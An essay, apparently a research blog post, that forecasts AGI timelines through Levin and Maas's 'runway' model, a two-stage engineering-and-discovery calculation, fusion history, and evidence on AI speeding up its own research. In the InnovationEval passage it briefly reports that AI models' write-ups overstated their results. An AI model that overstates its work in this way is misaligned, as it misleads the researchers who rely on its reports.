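In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how to tell when a huge engineering project would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their answer depends on the problem's surface area, or how easily it can be divided up. A problem with a small surface area may need several theoretical breakthroughs in sequence, so hiring thousands more researchers helps little. When the surface area is large, researchers know the sub-problems and can work on them in parallel, so more money speeds up the work.

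In 1932, the US government could have spent 40% of the country's GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the job into tasks. Ten years later, the tasks included separating isotopes and designing explosive lenses, and engineers could start on all of them.

Levin and Maas call a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project a sprint. The runway begins when the surface area is large enough for a sprint to succeed. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, a share that would have been about $80 billion a year in 2020. The bomb took three and a half years and the Moon landing took eight, so a sprint might shorten a wait of more than a decade to somewhere in that range.

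They described three scenarios for AI. In the first, which they thought most likely, the field is approaching the runway but needs more basic research. In the second, it is already on the runway, perhaps because making existing systems larger will be enough. In the third, there is no runway, because a late discovery that no crash programme could have hurried suddenly turns existing computers and software into AGI.

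Levin and Maas considered the third scenario unlikely because the closest precedents, including the atomic bomb, Apollo and the Human Genome Project, all needed large-scale engineering. But they chose those precedents from famous large projects, which by definition needed large-scale engineering. A small group invented the transistor without a sprint, although getting it into production then took years of engineering.

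### The 2020 judgement against 2026

In 2020 Levin and Maas relied heavily on investment levels as evidence of whether AGI was within reach. They reasoned that if anyone could have made a convincing case that it was, Silicon Valley would have been investing far more. No AI laboratory had annual funding in the billions of dollars, though five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million.

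The evidence now points the other way. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Levin and Maas's clearest mistake was expecting that private companies could not afford a sprint.

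Money was only part of one of the six signals proposed for judging surface area. The table compares all six with the situation in 2026.

| Signal | What would suggest a runway | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-problems | A list of tasks that together would produce AGI | Companies aim to build automated AI researchers, but there is no agreed list |
| Production function | A known relation between resources and results | Good for predicting a model's error on text, poor for many abilities |
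| Capital | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Very large spending on computing, though better methods also matter a great deal |
| Parallelism | Several ways round each obstacle | Many competing projects, most of them built on similar neural networks |
| Feedback | Quick tests of each new approach | Fast in coding and mathematics, slow in choosing what to research |
| Behaviour | Laboratories or governments suddenly commit far more money | Clearly present |

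Four of these signals are only partial evidence of a runway, and the first, which is closest to an engineering plan, is still largely missing. The change in behaviour is also weaker evidence than it looks, because data centres serve paying customers as well as researchers, and a company may invest because its rivals do. Even investors who agree can be wrong, as DARPA was about machine intelligence in the 1980s. Levin and Maas accept that nine sprints out of ten might begin too early, but argue that the possibility of a sprint still matters if the tenth succeeds.

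The later spending does not prove that Levin and Maas were wrong in 2020 to judge that the field was not yet on the runway. If today's methods lead to AGI with only more engineering, the field may already have been on the runway when GPT-3 appeared, and investors had not noticed. If another major discovery is needed, Levin and Maas were right and the field may still not be there. In either case, the lack of large budgets in 2020 was mainly evidence of what investors believed.

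### A Manhattan Project for AI

Calls for a national crash programme predate the recent spending. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina responded to several such calls, including one from Ron Brachman, who had run a DARPA programme on cognitive systems. Brachman thought such a project might be necessary just to give a machine the competence of a three-year-old. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

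Three of Martin and Halina's objections concern the circumstances of the bomb project: refugee physicists had gathered in one country, money was almost unlimited, and everyone feared Hitler. The other two concern the problem itself. Physicists already understood the principles of the bomb, and the goal was clear. Everyone on the project knew after the first test that it had succeeded, whereas researchers don't agree on what would count as AGI. Martin and Halina think AI is more like the electrical grid, which many companies built piece by piece while people argued about who should control it.

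Martin and Halina's objection about money has held up worst over time. They also make the physics sound more settled than it was, since Los Alamos had to abandon its plutonium gun when reactor-made plutonium behaved unexpectedly. Their point about the goal is much stronger. A manager can't work back from a requirement that nobody can state, and two forecasters who predict "AGI" for the same year may have different machines in mind.

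A company can organise an engineering project without defining general intelligence by aiming for something narrower, such as an AI that does the work of its own researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines AI researchers as superhuman if a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. This is still hard to test in advance, but it is much closer to a specification than general intelligence is.

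A government project would also add less today than it would have in 2020. If companies already spend on the scale of a sprint, the state's main contribution would be to combine their researchers and computers under one direction. Levin and Maas warn that a government which believes it is on the runway may reason that a rival can sprint too, and so start at once even if it doubts the science. The rush could compromise safety. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against an American Manhattan Project for AGI, partly because it could provoke rivals to sabotage it.

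### A two-stage forecast

A forecaster who does not know whether a technology still needs a discovery can make a useful estimate by treating the engineering and the discovery separately. Suppose a company plans to build a new technology in three years. Such projects typically take 50% longer than planned, roughly the overrun RAND found in missile programmes, so the engineering should take about 4.5 years.

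Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the plan lacks an essential idea, and that researchers have a 20% chance of finding a missing idea in any given year. If an idea is missing, finding it takes five years on average. The median is only about three years, because some searches last much longer, and one search in ten lasts more than about ten. Assuming engineers can't start until researchers find the idea, the average forecast is:

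4.5 + (0.4 × 5) = 6.5 years

The technology has a 60% chance of arriving at 4.5 years and hardly any chance of arriving at exactly 6.5 years, the average. The chance that it takes more than 4.5 + x years is 0.4 × 0.8ˣ, which gives a 12% chance of waiting more than ten years and a 5% chance of waiting more than about 14.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumptions | Median | Average | One chance in ten of taking longer than |
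|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 years | 6.5 years | 10.7 years |
| No overrun | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 100% overrun | 6.0 | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| 20% chance that an idea is missing | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| 80% chance that an idea is missing | 6.6 | 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 40% chance a year of finding it | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 10% chance a year of finding it | 4.5 | 8.5 | 17.7 |

The yearly chance of discovery affects the late dates most, but changing it does not change the median. At 5% a year, the average wait would be 12.5 years, with a one in ten chance of waiting more than 31. The yearly chance is also the hardest input to estimate, because forecasters can look up how late engineering projects usually run but have no comparable record for an idea that nobody has described.

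The median forecast depends mainly on whether an idea is missing at all. If the chance of a missing idea is below 50%, the median is the engineering time. Two people can therefore publish the same median while disagreeing widely about the risk of a long delay, so a forecast should also give a date from the late end of its range.

The calculation leaves out concurrency. If the search takes five years and engineers can complete two years of their work during it, the total falls from 9.5 years to 7.5. But if the discovery changes the design, they will have to redo some of that work. DARPA lost time this way when it scheduled a driverless vehicle around vision software that nobody had yet invented.

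### Fusion as a test

Controlled fusion is a good test of the method because people have been forecasting it for about seventy years. Fusion joins light atoms and releases energy, as in the Sun. A power station would have to keep the fuel hot and confined long enough to produce more electricity than it consumed.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, 1955: a way to control fusion within two decades | A European machine first released more than a megawatt of fusion power in 1991, using far more than it produced |
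| US government plan, 1976: a demonstration power plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on funding | Funding fell below the lowest level in the plan, and nobody built the plant |
| ITER, 2006: first operation in 2016 | In 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034 |
| National Ignition Facility, 2009: ignition by 2012 | Ignition in December 2022 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021: net energy from its SPARC machine by 2025 | By 2025 the company's target was 2027 |

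The early fusion forecasts are consistent with the idea that a discovery was missing. Hot fuel escaped from magnetic fields in ways physicists had not expected, and the Soviet tokamak, the design most large machines now use, won wide acceptance only in the late 1960s. A more recent advance came from outside fusion research. Physicists discovered a new class of superconductors in 1986, and manufacturers later turned them into tape for much stronger magnets, which allow SPARC to be far smaller than ITER. A larger fusion budget would probably not have produced that discovery sooner.

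The two-stage method also explains why fusion always seems to be the same number of years away. If researchers have a constant 20% chance each year of finding a missing idea, the expected wait is five years today and still five years after a decade of failure. But a decade of failure should make a forecaster doubt the 20%. Suppose the forecaster initially thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. After ten years without a discovery, the probability that it is 5% rises to 85%, and the expected further wait rises from 12.5 years to almost 18.

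ITER is a very large tokamak that seven members, including the European Union, China and the United States, are building in France. It is a failure of engineering more than of discovery. The original schedule allowed ten years from the 2006 agreement to first operation, and the schedule proposed in 2024 would extend this to 28 years. Although the machine should be more complete when it starts in 2034 than was first planned, a 50% allowance for overruns would have been far too small.

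The method assumes that somebody pays for the engineering, so a complete forecast needs a third input, the chance that sponsors will fund it at the planned rate. The American planners of 1976 gave different dates for different budgets and predicted that with the lowest budget, a demonstration plant might never be built. It would be unfair to count their 1990 date as a failed prediction, since the government never provided the money it required. Even ITER was expected to cost just under $2 billion a year in the figure that Levin and Maas use, about a fortieth of the spending rate in their sprint.

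The 2022 fusion ignition result shows how far a proof of principle can be from a product. Lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules. But the facility drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to fire the lasers, so the fusion output was only about 1% of the electricity used. More efficient lasers would need less electricity, but a power station would also have to repeat the shot several times a second.

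Private companies had raised nearly $10 billion for fusion by mid-2025, and one of them, Helion, has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. The new money should speed up the engineering, and it makes the old pattern of cancelled and underfunded plans a poorer guide to future progress. But it doesn't justify taking the companies' dates at face value, particularly after SPARC's two-year delay.

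### Does AI need another idea?

Several of AI's best-known researchers think current methods are missing something. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build GPT-3, said in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps five to twenty years away. Yann LeCun still doubts that language models will be enough, and his new company works on world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment.

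A forecaster can think that AGI will probably need new breakthroughs and still expect it soon. Demis Hassabis, for example, said in December 2025 that larger versions of existing systems might be enough for AGI, but guessed that it would take one or two more breakthroughs. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. Two breakthroughs made one after the other, each with a 20% chance per year, would take ten years on average. Hassabis must therefore expect breakthroughs to come much faster than that, or now think that fewer are needed.

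In November 2026, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. By this he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Hassabis's standard for AGI is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether a system that knew only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity. As Martin and Halina's objection would suggest, these are different targets, and a system could meet Legg's years before one passed Hassabis's test.

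People at the other extreme think continued engineering will be enough. Many of them now expect engineers to build AI systems that can do research and supply any missing ideas, rather than only larger models. If they are right, the yearly chance of discovery will rise as the technology improves, and the two stages will no longer be independent.

### When AI does the research

The effect depends on which stage AI speeds up. The table again uses the original example, in which engineering takes 4.5 years and there is a 40% chance that an idea is missing.

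| Effect of AI | Median | Average | One chance in ten of taking longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 years | 6.5 years | 10.7 years |
| Engineering twice as fast | 2.3 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Both twice as fast | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.4 |

If AI speeds up only the engineering, the forecast date moves earlier but depends more on how long it takes to find the missing idea. That search takes up 31% of the average total time without AI, and 47% if AI doubles the speed of engineering. Evidence that AI writes code quickly is therefore of little use for estimating the risk of a long delay.

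The evidence for faster engineering is strong. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they complete successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. In March 2025 it was about one hour. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tested. The horizons themselves were less certain, because errors in the human completion times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

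Even specialists have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she thought this was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's later figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the forecast was right.

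Real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolations put the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A forecaster who uses METR's trend to predict when AI will be able to do particular work in a company should therefore expect later dates than the trend suggests.

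### Faster experiments and new ideas

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure research skill separately from coding skill. They gave a model one of eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same conditions without AI advice. They used the best human attempt as the standard.

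The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model reaches the same score with 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much to run. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

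Ignoring how much computing each model used, final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Models are reaching good results much sooner, but the quality of their best results is not improving at the same rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and gave them to the models, so they did not test whether a model could find a problem worth solving. Their results are good evidence that AI can speed up exploration within a known problem.

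Epoch AI's InnovationEval comes closer to testing whether AI can supply the missing idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) examined whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human method they had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

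The test covers only one invention, and the two models were not the most capable available by the end of 2026. It also sets a high standard, since most human researchers would probably fail to match a chosen published discovery within a fixed budget. Still, it is the most direct evidence on whether AI raises the yearly chance of a breakthrough, and it supports a short forecast less strongly than TasteVal does.

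Models' judgement seems weak elsewhere too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good. If finding the missing ideas depends mainly on choosing good directions, AI could make ordinary research much faster while improving the search for breakthroughs only a little.

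### Has research already sped up?

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. As summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. But outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

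A simpler explanation for at least part of the speed-up is that companies began training models to reason step by step. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace when it began doing this in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled about a year later, and suggests that Anthropic adopted the same method late. Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. If this explanation is right, one human discovery caused the increase, and there is no reason to expect AI to keep multiplying the pace of progress.

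OpenAI's data on its base models, which have had only pre-training, raise the same question. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the prediction error of 13 such models on OpenAI's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the sevenfold change than AI taking over the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and unused computing power in a few months. Using that backlog would produce a sudden drop in error even if people had done all the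 research.

The error is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't depend on the later training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Broader capability indexes did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use a longer written output, but this is still a hypothesis.

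If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, the error should fall more slowly again in 2027. If AI systems doing research are responsible, the fast decline should continue or steepen as the models improve. Until then, it seems reasonable to think that AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies, but by somewhat less than METR's central estimate.

### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Lifland and colleagues largely accepted METR's report. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, a speedup that large in November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

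Several forecasting methods gave similar dates. One extrapolates from recent improvements in research skill, another from the productivity gains that staff report, and a third from the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated. But these methods are not independent, because they rely on recent trends at a few companies, and several use information from the same company. If the 2026 speed-up was a one-off, most of them will be wrong together, much as parallel prototypes fail together if they share a faulty alloy.

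TasteVal shows how sensitive such models can be. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an earlier version of the forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this naive because it assumes that skill on eight problems with quick feedback carries over to frontier research and that the new trend continues.

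Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence that AI will soon automate AI research has become much stronger. He separates this from a conclusion people often draw with it, that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more computers. That would happen only if better AI does more research, the extra research does not run short of computing for experiments, and it leads to better AI. A doubling of speed without an obvious shortage of computing rules out the most pessimistic views about that shortage, but computing could still become the limit later. Some new methods may also work only in models larger than a company can yet train.

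Experts disagreed widely before these results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who took part, in August and September 2025. Twenty of this small sample named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see the strongest systems first, though they also have a stronger incentive to believe in them. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress before 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

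Slowing down now looks less likely than it did then, and a median forecast of two or three years for an automated AI researcher is reasonable. Forecasters should still leave a substantial chance of a much longer wait, because nobody has yet shown that AI can reliably supply a major missing idea. Repeating Epoch AI's test with the newest models, on several discoveries they had never seen, would change that estimate more than another doubling of METR's time horizon would.
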